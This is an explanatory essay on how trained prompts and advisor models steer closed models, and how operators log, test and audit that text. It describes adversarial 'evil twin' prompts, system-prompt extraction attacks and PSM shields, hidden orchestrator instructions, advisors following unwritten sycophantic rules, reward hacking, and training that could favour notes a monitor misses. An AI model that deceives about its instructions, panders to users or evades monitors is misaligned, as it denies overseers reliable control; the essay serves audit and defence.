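The search for a twin uses gradients, so it requires access to the model's weights. A customer can still run the search on an open model and send the resulting twin to a closed one. Melamed and colleagues sent 100 twins found using Vicuna to closed models that are now old, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original request. It gave its top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, 62 of GPT-4's own, 54 of Claude 3 Sonnet's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's.

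*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) found that models can even learn from such text. The researchers replaced the instructions in LIMA, a small set of high-quality training examples, with garbled equivalents. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on the garbled set and compared each with the same model fine-tuned on the originals. On one benchmark, the models trained on garbled instructions won 49.78%, 47.13% and 52.22% of the comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Because all three models were open-weight, the experiment doesn't show that a customer with text-only access could find and use such strings.

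The two studies disagree about how models read garbled text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* concludes that models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. Melamed and colleagues had already found evidence against a similar explanation. When they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word, the model's behaviour generally changed more for twins than for ordinary prompts, so few of the odd tokens were padding. The disagreement may come from what each study measured, since losing a token can change the probabilities of a response without making the response worse.

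### What keeps the text in plain language

The methods that produce readable text differ from the others mainly in who or what writes the candidates:

| Study | What writes the candidates | Access needed to the steered model | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | A language model that revises whole prompts | Text only | Plain English |
| Asawa and colleagues | An instruction-following model trained by reinforcement learning | Text only | Plain English in the published examples |
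| Deng and colleagues | A small trained layer that picks one token at a time | Text and label probabilities | Often gibberish |
| Melamed and colleagues | An algorithm that swaps single tokens | Weights | Mostly garbled |

A prompt that starts as good English can become unreadable during training. The evil twins began as sentences written by GPT-4 and lost their grammar because the algorithm favoured any token that improved the match. In GEPA, a language model writes every revision, and it normally writes the way people do. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the prompt-writing model to produce such text.

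They also suggest using reinforcement learning to make that model a better prompt writer. If the model were rewarded only for the final score, training would push its wording toward whatever raises that score, as it does with an advisor's, and GEPA might lose some of the legibility that makes it attractive.

Training can also penalise unnatural text. Melamed and colleagues tried a fluency penalty, which amounts to maximising

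(1/*n*) Σ log *M*( *d*ᵢ | *a* ) + *γ* log *M*(*a*)

The last term favours prompts to which the model assigns high probability, and a larger *γ* gives it more weight. The penalty produced more fluent prompts with fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original less closely than prompts made without it in 70% of direct comparisons. The fluent prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time. Removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, to leave only common English ones, reduced the number of odd characters without a significant loss.

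The KL term in GRPO has a similar effect on an advisor, though the Conductor was trained without this term and its instructions were still readable enough for Nielsen and colleagues to study. Both penalties only keep the text close to ordinary language, and a very probable sentence can still be false or have a hidden effect.

The length of training probably matters too, because a longer run gives strange wording more chances to appear and be reinforced. Asawa and colleagues trained each advisor on its examples between 5 and 40 times, which comes to roughly 140 to 250 batches of tasks per advisor at the published batch sizes. The before-and-after examples in the paper remain in plain English, but there are only a few, and the researchers don't report measuring readability during training. Training for ten times as long might produce a different result.

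Still, an advisor may drift from readable language more slowly than a chain of thought would under similar training. Training a reasoning model can change both how it writes and how it reads its own writing, so it could develop a private shorthand. An advisor writes for a closed model that stays fixed, so a strange word helps only if that model already responds to it. We know from the evil twins that such words exist, but Melamed and colleagues needed gradients to find them, while an advisor has to find them by chance.

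### What transfer and paraphrase can show

An instruction can work on several models without being interpretable. The gibberish from *RLPrompt* and many of the evil twins also worked on other models, though they aren't interpretable. Asawa and colleagues argue that their advice must be interpretable because it also helps models that took no part in the training, but this shows only that the advice doesn't depend entirely on the quirks of one model. Models trained on similar text may share responses that no person would expect.

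Paraphrasing is a better check on whether the meaning does the work. Someone who doesn't know how the reward works rewrites the instruction in different words while keeping its meaning. The operator then scores the closed model with the original *a*, with the paraphrase *a*′ and with no instruction at all. The share of the improvement that survives is

*r* = ( *J*(*a*′) − *J*(none) ) / ( *J*(*a*) − *J*(none) )

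Suppose the model gets 65% of tax figures right without advice, 77% with it and 74% with the paraphrase. The paraphrase keeps 9 of the 12 percentage points gained, so *r* is 9/12, or 0.75, and most of the benefit probably came from what the advice means. If *r* were close to zero, the benefit would depend on the exact words, and the firm would learn very little about why the advice works by reading it for its meaning.

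The operator can't interpret a low score without a baseline, however, because models are also sensitive to the wording of ordinary prompts. One prompt in the evil-twin study was a request for an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. GPT-4's guess, a question about what issues the use of AI might cause, had a divergence of 14.0 from the original, compared with 4.3 for the garbled twin. To a person, the guess would mean nearly the same as the original, yet it changed the model's responses more than the garbled twin did. The operator should therefore also paraphrase some hand-written instructions and measure how much of their effect survives.

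The choice of paraphraser also matters, because a language model might decode a garbled prompt into proper English and hide the fact that people can't read the original. It might also copy an influential word such as "quantum" because the word looks like part of the meaning. Melamed and colleagues mention paraphrasing and filters that reject improbable text as defences against harmful twins.

A high score on a paraphrase check also doesn't show that people can predict what an instruction will do. The instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" would probably still make the model endorse conspiracy theories after a faithful paraphrase. The effect would depend on the instruction's meaning, but few readers would predict it. Asawa and colleagues don't report a paraphrase check on their advisors' notes.

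### When every input gets its own advice

The case that people can understand trained instructions is strongest for a single fixed prompt, because a person can read all of it before anyone uses it. An advisor is harder to understand because its method for choosing what to write remains in its weights.

Training can make the individual notes easier to follow. In one software-repair example, the advisor's note before training was a four-step plan with sample code. After training, it was an instruction for the closed model to inspect one property, with a single command that would find it in the files. For Alex, a reader who secretly wanted 1,000-word reviews, the advisor recommended three or four sentences before training and 1,000 words after.

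In its note, the trained advisor also wrote that Alex liked detailed analysis, and it suggested discussing the plot, the characters and the themes. The advisor had learned the right number, but the reward measured only length, so training never tested the plausible reasons that came with it. A reader could easily form false beliefs about what Alex likes, even though every sentence in the note is clear.

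A more serious problem is that an advisor can follow a rule it never writes down. GEPA's prompt had to state the sycophancy rule in full because it had to cover both trusting and sceptical people. An advisor trained on the same reward could tell the closed model to reassure one person and correct another, without mentioning trust in either note. Each note would look like reasonable advice for that person. To find the rule, someone would need access to both the notes and the records of many people, and would have to compare them.

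## Who can see everything the closed model is told?

Finding a rule that an advisor follows but never writes down requires a saved record of its notes. The tax firm trains and runs its own advisor, so it can save every note. Other operators rent an advisor from a supplier or turn on one that the model's provider runs, and they may never see the notes that steer the model. Users normally don't see the notes in any of these arrangements.

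### When the operator runs the component

The tax firm's own software puts each request together, so it can save the whole text when it sends the request. If it saves only the conversation, it may lose the advice.

This would happen with AdviSD, the training method described earlier. Before each response, the program builds a temporary request from the conversation so far and the new advice. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues then add the response to the conversation but leave out the advice. Suppose the advisor writes a note to look up the passenger's identifier before booking a flight. The saved conversation would show the closed model looking up the passenger with no apparent prompting. An investigator who read only the saved conversation would attribute the advisor's decisions, including its mistakes, to the closed model.

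The advisor works from a separate input, which includes its earlier notes. The firm needs that input too if it wants to find out why the advisor wrote something. It should also record each time the advisor abstains, because otherwise an abstention looks the same as a lost note.

### When a supplier runs it

Sakana AI's Fugu, launched in June 2026, is an orchestrator that customers use as if it were one model. They send a request to a single address, and Fugu decides which other models work on it. In its launch announcement, Sakana AI promised that the complexity of coordinating several models "never reaches your code". This saves developers work, but it also means their logs don't include the instructions Fugu sends to the other models.

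How much text is hidden from the customer depends on the version of Fugu. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the basic version writes no instructions. A small added layer uses the numbers inside Fugu's own language model to score each available worker, then passes the request to the one it selects. This happens before Fugu generates any text, so there is no text that could explain the choice, and only the worker's name is hidden from the customer.

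Fugu Ultra, which builds on the Conductor, writes instructions for its workers. Nielsen and colleagues could read the Conductor's instructions because they ran it themselves, but Fugu Ultra's customers cannot read the ones it writes. The FAQ in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* describes the choice of models and how Fugu coordinates them as proprietary and "not exposed by design".

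Customers can see how much hidden text they are paying for. According to Sakana AI's *Models*, Fugu Ultra reports how many tokens the orchestration read and wrote, and charges for them at the normal rate. WaveSpeedAI's *Fugu Ultra API Guide* describes one engineer's coding test in which a single answer involved 26,404 of these tokens, about 8.8 times as many as the answer itself. This is one second-hand result, and the total probably counts some text more than once because several models read it. Still, the customer in that test could read only a small part of what the models exchanged.

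A tax firm might worry more about where its clients' data goes. Customers of basic Fugu can exclude particular models, but the pools for Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed unless a large customer negotiates something else. Sakana AI names a few models that are not in Fugu Ultra's pool, including GPT-6 Astra, but a firm using Fugu Ultra could not tell which company's model had read a particular client's profile. A firm using basic Fugu won't be able to identify the worker from its bill either, because from January 5, 2027, the rates will be the same whichever models Fugu uses. Sakana AI does not yet offer Fugu in the European Union and says it is still working towards compliance with data protection and other rules there.

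Sakana AI can keep the full record because its system sends the instructions and collects the results. Its *Privacy Policy* lists debugging, investigating incidents and, unless the customer opts out, training models among the company's uses of personal data. The providers of the worker models receive only the requests sent to their own models, so an auditor who wanted to reconstruct a whole plan would have to ask Sakana AI.

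A service built from several agents can show its customers more than this. In OpenAI's agent service, customers can look up which delegated agent ran a particular command. They can also export traces of the session and inspect them with other software, if OpenAI has enabled this for their organisation.

### When the provider runs it

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version of an advisor that it runs itself. Unlike the advisors described so far, it is neither small nor trained by the customer. The operator chooses a cheaper Claude model to do the work and a second Claude model to advise it. The advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 41.2% with Claude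 Opus 4.6 as its advisor.

A consultation has four steps:

1. The working model calls the advisor without writing a question.
2. Anthropic's servers send the advisor the whole transcript, including the operator's system prompt, the tool descriptions and results, and what the working model has written so far.
3. The advisor writes its advice, following a system prompt that Anthropic supplies.
4. The servers discard the advisor's reasoning and give the advice to the working model.

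The advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The operator receives it in plain text when Claude Opus 4.8 is the advisor, but as an encrypted string when the advisor is the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The operator has to send this string back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it and put the plain text into the working model's prompt. The working model can therefore read the advice from either advisor, but the operator can read it only from Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no reason for the encryption in the documentation or the launch post.

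The operator can still see when a consultation took place, which model gave the advice and how many tokens it used. The working model's next steps may also hint at what the advice was. In Anthropic's plain-text example, the advisor recommends a particular method for coordinating parts of a program, and the working model then writes that it is using that method. If the advice had been encrypted, the operator could have guessed the method from this, but not what else the advisor had written.

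For programming tasks, Anthropic suggests adding "Give the advice serious weight" to the working model's system prompt. Under the suggested instructions, the model should depart from the advice if a step fails or direct evidence contradicts a specific claim, but it should not treat passing its own test as proof that the advice is wrong. This may well be sensible when a stronger model advises a weaker one, but if the advice is encrypted, the operator is telling the model to defer to text that the operator can't check. An operator who wants to read the advice can choose Opus 4.8 as the advisor, though it cannot advise Anthropic's strongest models because of the capability rule.

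Encryption also affects what an investigator can recover later. Anthropic says that, except for what it calls Covered Models, its servers store nothing from the advisor after the response. For other models, the only surviving copy of the advice may be the encrypted string in the operator's files. An auditor would then need the string from the operator and Anthropic's help to decrypt it. If the operator had saved only the visible conversation, the auditor would have no string to decrypt.

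### Text that providers add themselves

Even an operator that saves every request may not have everything the closed model reads, because the provider can add text after the request arrives. The advisor tool does this in small ways. Its built-in description encourages the working model to ask for advice near the start of a complex task and when it runs into difficulty. If the advice reaches a length limit set by the operator, Anthropic's servers append a notice for the working model that the advice is incomplete. When the result is encrypted, the operator cannot read this notice, but a separate status field shows that the advice was cut short.

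These additions are documented and probably harmless, but added text can have much larger effects. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which users could not see.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts. Anthropic had started publishing the prompts for its own Claude apps in 2024. Outsiders can read a published prompt for objectionable rules and compare it with earlier versions. However, they have to trust that it matches the text in use, and an employee who secretly changes the live prompt is unlikely to update the public copy. Only an automatic link between the two would reliably expose such a change. A published system prompt also covers only the standing instructions, so it would not reveal what an advisor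 writes for a particular client.

### Why companies keep prompts secret

*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) gives several reasons for hiding a system prompt. The prompt may contain business rules that distinguish a company's product from the underlying general model, and a competitor who obtained it might be able to copy the service. People also buy and sell good prompts, which gives others a reason to steal them. If the prompt was optimised, the company has also paid for the search that produced it.

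A supplier also has reason to hide an advisor's notes because competitors could use them to train their own advisor. The prompt rewriter by Cheng and colleagues needed only about 14,000 training pairs, which a busy customer could collect quickly. A provider might have the same concern about text written by its strongest model, although Anthropic has not given this as the reason it encrypts advice.

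The other argument for keeping prompts secret is security. A prompt may describe how a service connects to other systems or list the criteria it uses to block requests. An attacker who knows these details can plan a more effective attack.

These are good reasons not to show the text to everyone, but they don't justify hiding it from every outsider. An auditor could read the tax firm's prompts under a confidentiality agreement without the firm's competitors learning anything. A supplier could let customers read the instructions used in their own requests and forbid them by contract from training on the text. A contract wouldn't stop a dishonest customer, so a supplier might prefer to release records only when something has gone wrong. Anthropic's encrypted strings could in principle work this way, since its servers can already decrypt them.

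Attackers can often get a closed model to reveal its system prompt just by asking in the right way, which also weakens the security argument. Jawad and Brunel cite reports from 2023 of people recovering the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat with simple questions. A prompt therefore shouldn't contain passwords or secret keys, and a blocking rule that works only while nobody knows it gives limited protection. Secrecy may still slow an attacker down, which has some value if the service has other defences.

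### Optimising a prompt to stay secret

Prompt search can also make a prompt harder to extract. PSM, short for Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, leaves the operator's system prompt *P* unchanged and looks for a short text *S*, called a shield, to add at the end. The search needs only text access to the closed model. Its aim is

min over *S* of *L*(*P* ⊕ *S*), subject to *U*(*P* ⊕ *S*) ≥ *τ*

*L* measures leakage. For each of 50 attacks, the program calculates what share of the prompt's words reappear in the model's output in their original order, and *L* is a smoothed version of the highest share. In a typical attack, the attacker claims that the conversation so far was a test and asks the model to repeat its system prompt as Python code. *U* measures usefulness on ordinary questions. It is the similarity between the model's answers and GPT-4o's reference answers, relative to the similarity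 without the shield.

In practice, the search minimises a single number:

*L* + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − *U*)

Lower scores are better, so a shield with *L* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.9, which scores 0.9, beats a much less leaky one with *L* = 0.5 and *U* = 0.85, which scores 5.5. The penalty rules out shields that protect the prompt by making the model useless. In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-4o mini reads the best shields so far with their scores and proposes five more, much as in OPRO.

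Jawad and Brunel tested the shields against attacks that the search had not used. One set contained 22 polite requests for the hidden rules. The table shows what share of 30 system prompts each request extracted, on average. The prompts were written to resemble those of real applications. A language model judged whether the output contained a paraphrase of the full prompt.

| Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
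|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 78% | 32% |
| A decoy prompt about being a superhero | 54% | 62% | 40% |
| An instruction not to reveal the prompt | 40% | 47% | 16% |
| PSM | 13% | 4% | 6% |

A filter that blocks any output containing five consecutive words from the prompt cut GPT-4.1 mini's leakage from 59% to 3% on a different set of attacks, while PSM cut it to 5%. When the same attacks also asked for the answer in another language, leakage was 48% with the filter and 6% with PSM. The shields barely reduced usefulness by the paper's measure, on which scores ranged from 99.7% to 114.8%. A score above 100% means the answers became more like GPT-4o's, which doesn't necessarily make them better.

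The judge counted an attack as a success only if the output preserved the prompt's full meaning, so an attack that revealed half of the rules would have counted as a failure. Jawad and Brunel left attacks over several conversation turns to future work, and warn that the shields may not stop kinds of attack that were not part of the search.

A journalist or researcher who has no agreement with the operator can sometimes find out what a chatbot has been told by asking it, as people did with Bing Chat. A PSM shield blocks these people as well as those trying to steal the prompt. PSM's score also doesn't measure whether the model is honest about the prompt, so a shield that makes the model deny having any instructions could score as well as one that makes it politely decline to share them. The operator still has the original text, so an auditor who needs it should ask the operator rather than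 the model.

### What a complete log contains

To reconstruct why a client got a particular answer, an investigator needs five records. How many of them the operator can keep depends on who runs the component:

| Record | Operator's own advisor | Fugu Ultra | Anthropic's advisor with encrypted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request as sent | Complete, except for text the provider adds | Only the customer's request to Fugu | Complete, but with the advice unreadable |
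| Component version | The exact weights | A version name | The name of the advising model |
| Closed model version | The name the provider gives it | Hidden | The name the provider gives it |
| Settings | All of the operator's choices | The customer's choices, but not those for the workers | All of the operator's choices |
| Output | Every response | The final response, without the workers' exchanges | Every response from the working model |

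The saved request should include the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any encrypted strings, in the order the operator sent them. Saving each request in full can take a lot of space, because every request in a long task repeats the conversation so far. If a software repair takes 26 requests and each adds one step, the files will contain 1 + 2 + … + 26 = 351 steps. The operator can save space by storing each step once, along with the temporary advice for each request and a *hash* of the full request. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. An investigator can rebuild the request from the parts and use the hash to check that nothing is missing.

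Some version names are only pointers. The name "fugu-ultra" currently points to version 2.0, but customers can also request versions 1.0 and 1.1 by their full names. A log that contains only the short name would not show which version answered. Sakana AI lists no numbered versions of basic Fugu, even though the company continuously updates its pool of models and retrains its coordinators. An operator using basic Fugu should at least record the date of every request. An operator that trains its own advisor should keep the old weights after each update, or it won't be able to find out what the earlier advisor would have written.

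The log should also show which settings had an effect. Fugu accepts a temperature and a *seed* (a number that normally makes random choices repeatable) but ignores both. A customer who logged a temperature of zero might wrongly assume that repeating the request would produce the same answer, so the log should also include the original output.

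## How can an operator test what an instruction does?

A complete log shows the tax firm every instruction its closed model received, but not how each one affected the model's answers. The model may ignore an instruction, apply it to clients it wasn't meant for, or react to a phrase that looks unimportant. Its chain of thought might explain an answer, but providers often withhold or summarise it.

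Current models also react differently to the same text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, had models choose repeatedly from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, before and after a change to the system prompt or settings. The large changes included a persona and an instruction to always pick the first option. Every large change detectably shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices in all 100 trials. Most did the same to Claude Sonnet 5.5, but at least one had no detectable effect on it in any trial. Both models received the same wording, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the text alone. The minor changes included a neutral system prompt and a lower limit on output length, and some of them also often shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices.

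### The paired test

A *paired test* runs the closed model on the same inputs with and without an instruction and compares the outputs. The tax firm could do this in five steps:

1. Choose past clients who played no part in training the component, including unusual ones on whom the instruction might go wrong.
2. Run the closed model on each client's profile with the instruction and again without it. Keep the model version, the settings and the rest of the prompt the same.
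3. Repeat both runs several times to average out the closed model's randomness.
4. Score every output on the task, and separately on a list of unwanted behaviours written before anyone saw the results. The people who mark the outputs should not know which ones had the instruction.
5. Compare the results client by client as well as on average.

The separate list matters because training has already raised the task score, possibly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The firm's list might include claiming a deduction without a supporting record, or inventing a figure missing from the profile.

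Suppose the firm tests one instruction on 200 clients, with a single run each way:

| | Right without the instruction | Wrong without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the instruction | 122 | 24 |
| Wrong with the instruction | 8 | 46 |

Accuracy rises from 65% to 73%. To judge whether this could be luck, the firm only needs the 32 clients for whom the two runs differ. If the instruction had no effect, each of these clients would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8, in either direction, is

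*p* = 2 × Σ C(32, *i*) / 2³², summed over *i* from 0 to 8, ≈ 0.007

where C(32, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* clients out of 32. Luck alone would produce such a result about seven times in 1,000, so the instruction probably helps.

The firm then makes the same comparison for unsupported deductions. Suppose these appeared for seven clients only with the instruction and for one client only without it. This gives *p* = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The firm should still read those seven answers, since reading them takes little time and the instruction may be causing serious errors. Even if none of the 200 outputs with the instruction had contained an unsupported deduction, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

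One run with the instruction and one without are enough for the overall comparison, because random changes go in both directions equally often. But they don't prove that the instruction caused the errors for the eight clients whose figures became wrong. If the model gets a client's figure right half the time whatever the prompt, two runs will disagree half the time. With ten runs each way, a drop from nine correct answers to one would be hard to explain as luck.

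An instruction can also change the output just by making the prompt longer or more demanding. A third set of runs, using advice written for a different client, would help separate this effect from the effect of the advice's content. AdviSD's with-and-without score is only a prediction, so it can't replace any of these runs.

When the firm tests an advisor, each client gets a different note, so the table measures the average effect of all the notes. An advisor could pass this test and still write a harmful note for the next client. To test a particular note, the firm has to run the profile of the client it was written for many times with the note and many times without it.

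### Deleting one sentence at a time

A paired test on a whole prompt doesn't show which part caused a change. The firm can find out more by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring the loss:

Δ_j = *J*(*a*) − *J*(*a* without sentence *j*)

*J* is the average score, as before. The firm can calculate the same difference for each unwanted behaviour. A 12-sentence prompt has 13 versions, including the full one, so running each version five times for each of 200 clients takes 13 × 200 × 5 = 13,000 calls to the closed model.

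Repetition within a prompt can hide a sentence's effect. Suppose two sentences both tell the model to check a deduction, and either one alone raises accuracy from 65% to 77%. Deleting just one of them leaves accuracy at 77%, so a reviewer might conclude that neither matters and remove both, which would return accuracy to 65%. Repetition can also hide the effect of harmful instructions, as with the leftover phrases that still caused some reward hacking after sanitisation. The firm can guard against this by deleting related sentences together and by adding each sentence on its own to a bare prompt.

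Testing many sentences also produces false findings. If none of 12 sentences has any effect and the tests are independent, there is about a 46% chance that at least one sentence will appear to have an effect at the 5% level. Before acting on an apparent effect, the firm should check it on new clients. Deleting a sentence can also break the remaining text, for example when "this amount" no longer refers to anything, and the model may then be reacting to the broken text.

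Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations built by altering a model's inputs are often misleading and can fail to identify what caused an output. Sentence deletion has a firmer basis than many such explanations because it tests the text itself, and the measured loss is real for the clients tested. However, a sentence with no measured effect on those clients may still harm others.

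### More instructions than anyone can read

The firm can read a fixed prompt in full, but an advisor may write a million notes a year. If one in 10,000 of them is harmful, about 100 clients will receive harmful advice, and a reviewer who reads a random sample will probably miss all of it. The chance that a sample of *n* notes contains at least one harmful note is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the share of notes that are harmful:

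| Notes read | Chance that the sample contains a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 300 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At one minute per note, reading 30,000 notes would take 500 hours. The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful note on sight. A reviewer who notices only half of them would have to read about 60,000 notes for a 95% chance of catching one. Reading notes one by one also won't reveal a rule that the advisor follows but never writes down.

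The firm can do better by choosing which notes to read. Suppose half of the harmful notes go to the 2% of clients with unusual tax affairs. One in 400 notes to those clients is then harmful, and a reviewer needs to read only about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of including a harmful one. This sample would miss the other half of the harmful notes, so the firm should also keep reading some notes chosen at random.

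### How far automated readers help

A language model could read every note and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful notes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million notes with 100 harmful ones, it would flag 90 of the harmful notes and about 10,000 harmless ones. A person would have to read about 112 flagged notes to find each harmful one, far fewer than the 10,000 needed under random sampling. But a reviewer who sees more than a hundred false alarms for every real one may start dismissing them all.

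The firm can estimate the catch rate by planting known harmful notes among the real ones. If the reader catches 90 out of 100, its true rate for notes of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant.

Some recent evidence suggests that automated readers miss subtle problems. A language model meant to remove such content had missed all the leftover phrases that Biddulph and Carroll found. A change in wording also misled the automated judge in Wahi's production system.

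A small change of style can also make an automated reader unreliable. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested whether software could tell from a model's outputs which system prompt had produced them. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that the software scores a true match above a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. Finding harmful advice is a different task, but the result suggests that an error rate measured on one style of text may not hold for another.

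An advisor's style can change whenever the firm retrains it. If the reward includes the reader's verdict, training may favour harmful notes that the reader misses. It would be safer to keep at least one reader out of training and use it only for checking.

### What an auditor can learn through text alone

Like a client, an outside auditor may only be able to submit a tax profile and read the answer. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more access than this.

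Asking a model a finite number of questions can reveal a failure but cannot prove that none exists. For example, a model might give conservatives and liberals the answers they want to hear. An auditor limited to text can only try examples and look for a difference. An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers could also test whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier could find one, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

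Second, the auditor can't examine the system's parts separately. A client who receives a wrong figure can't tell whether the advisor, the closed model or a filter on the output caused it. Third, a company that knows the test questions can correct its answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues therefore call for access to the model's internals and to information about its development, including training data, documentation and the company's own test results. They propose secure interfaces, supervised work at the company's offices and confidentiality rules to prevent leaks. Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

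Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a fuller case for testing through text. They argue that evidence from a system's answers can be attributed to that system with certainty, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Testing through text also protects trade secrets, works on any type of model and costs little enough to repeat often. But they call this access only the minimum auditors should receive, and they accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Both papers therefore support giving auditors more than text in some cases, and they disagree mainly about how often full access is necessary.

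Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose a regulator allows harmful advice in at most 1% of answers, and an auditor finds none in 200. If the law presumes that the service complies, the auditor has no evidence against it. If the operator has to prove compliance, 200 clean answers are not enough, because a service with a 1% failure rate would still give 200 clean answers about 13% of the time. The operator would need 299 clean answers to get that probability below 5%.

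If the operator of a steered service lets an auditor read the advice and switch the advisor off, the auditor can compare responses to the same inputs with and without the advisor. This largely separates the advisor's effects from the closed model's without access to either's weights. The operator can also let the auditor inspect its own advisor's weights, which doesn't require the provider's consent. Neither step would expose a rare fault inside the closed model, so Casper and colleagues' first argument still applies to that model.

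### Is the expected model answering?

A paired test's result applies only to the model tested. If a different model later answers the firm's requests, the instruction may have a different effect. This is a particular risk for operators who buy access through a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test based on their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical questions through Google's service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

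Asking a model for its name is a poor check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told several models in a system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, and this usually changed what the models said about themselves. A statistical comparison of many answers works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a trusted source and another from the service under test. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token, and calculate

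*D* = (average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

If the same model wrote both sets, *D* should be close to zero. The software shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates *D* each time, which shows how large *D* can get by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a compressed or watermarked model in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, and answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. For a closed model, an operator can use answers from the official service as the reference. The operator can also save answers from the day of its paired test and compare them with new ones, though this detects only changes made after that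 day.

A dishonest service can evade such tests. Cai and colleagues simulated a service that sent 20% of requests to a compressed version of the model, and the test detected this no better than chance. A service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Token probabilities give a stronger signal, but require a copy of the genuine weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. Secure hardware could confirm which weights are running. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, it slowed output by less than 3%. However, the provider has to install it and agree to provide the proof.

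The multiple-choice method from the start of this section is a cheaper way to check current models. Miao and colleagues asked five simple questions 50 times each and compared how often each option came up. They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and most substitutions were easy to detect. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-time cost of at most 96 cents for 5,000 reference answers.

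But as GPT-6 Sol's reactions showed, a new system prompt can set off this test even when the model is the same. An operator would want to know about a change to either the prompt or the model, but the test doesn't distinguish between the two. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a test that depends less on the prompt. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. Across 20 such situations, each repeated 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of open models.

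When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to otherwise unchanged models, their test gave a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 53% for another text-based test. Wang and colleagues measured these rates themselves, on only five models. If the rates hold more widely, an operator could run both kinds of test. A change in the answers without a change in the choice of tools would suggest that somebody had altered the prompt.

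### Is the expected prompt in use?

An operator who assembles its own requests can look up the prompt in its log. Someone without that log, such as a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot is using its published system prompt, has to infer it from the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues developed to find unauthorised copies of system prompts:

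1. Ask the service a set of questions, several times each.
2. Ask the same model the same questions with the known prompt in place.
3. Convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the vectors in each set.
4. Measure the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
5. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two sets many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, conclude that the prompts differ.

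Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for changes that push a model towards a belief. In one experiment, the altered prompts made the model believe in a particular conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this. The test questions covered general politics and didn't mention the theory. With GPT-4o, the method detected all 62 altered prompts and raised one false alarm among 38 unaltered ones. In an experiment based on the real system prompt of Grok 4, it detected all 37 alterations without a false alarm. With simpler prompts that gave the model a religious outlook, it missed four of 77 on GPT-4o.

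A result of "no difference found" means only that the method had too little evidence to detect a difference, so the prompts may still differ. The result also depends on the questions, since a rule that applies only to landlords may not change answers about wages. The method also assumes that the underlying model is the same, so an operator could mistake a routine update by the provider for a new prompt.

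A researcher who runs the test every week at the 5% level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the subtle changes.

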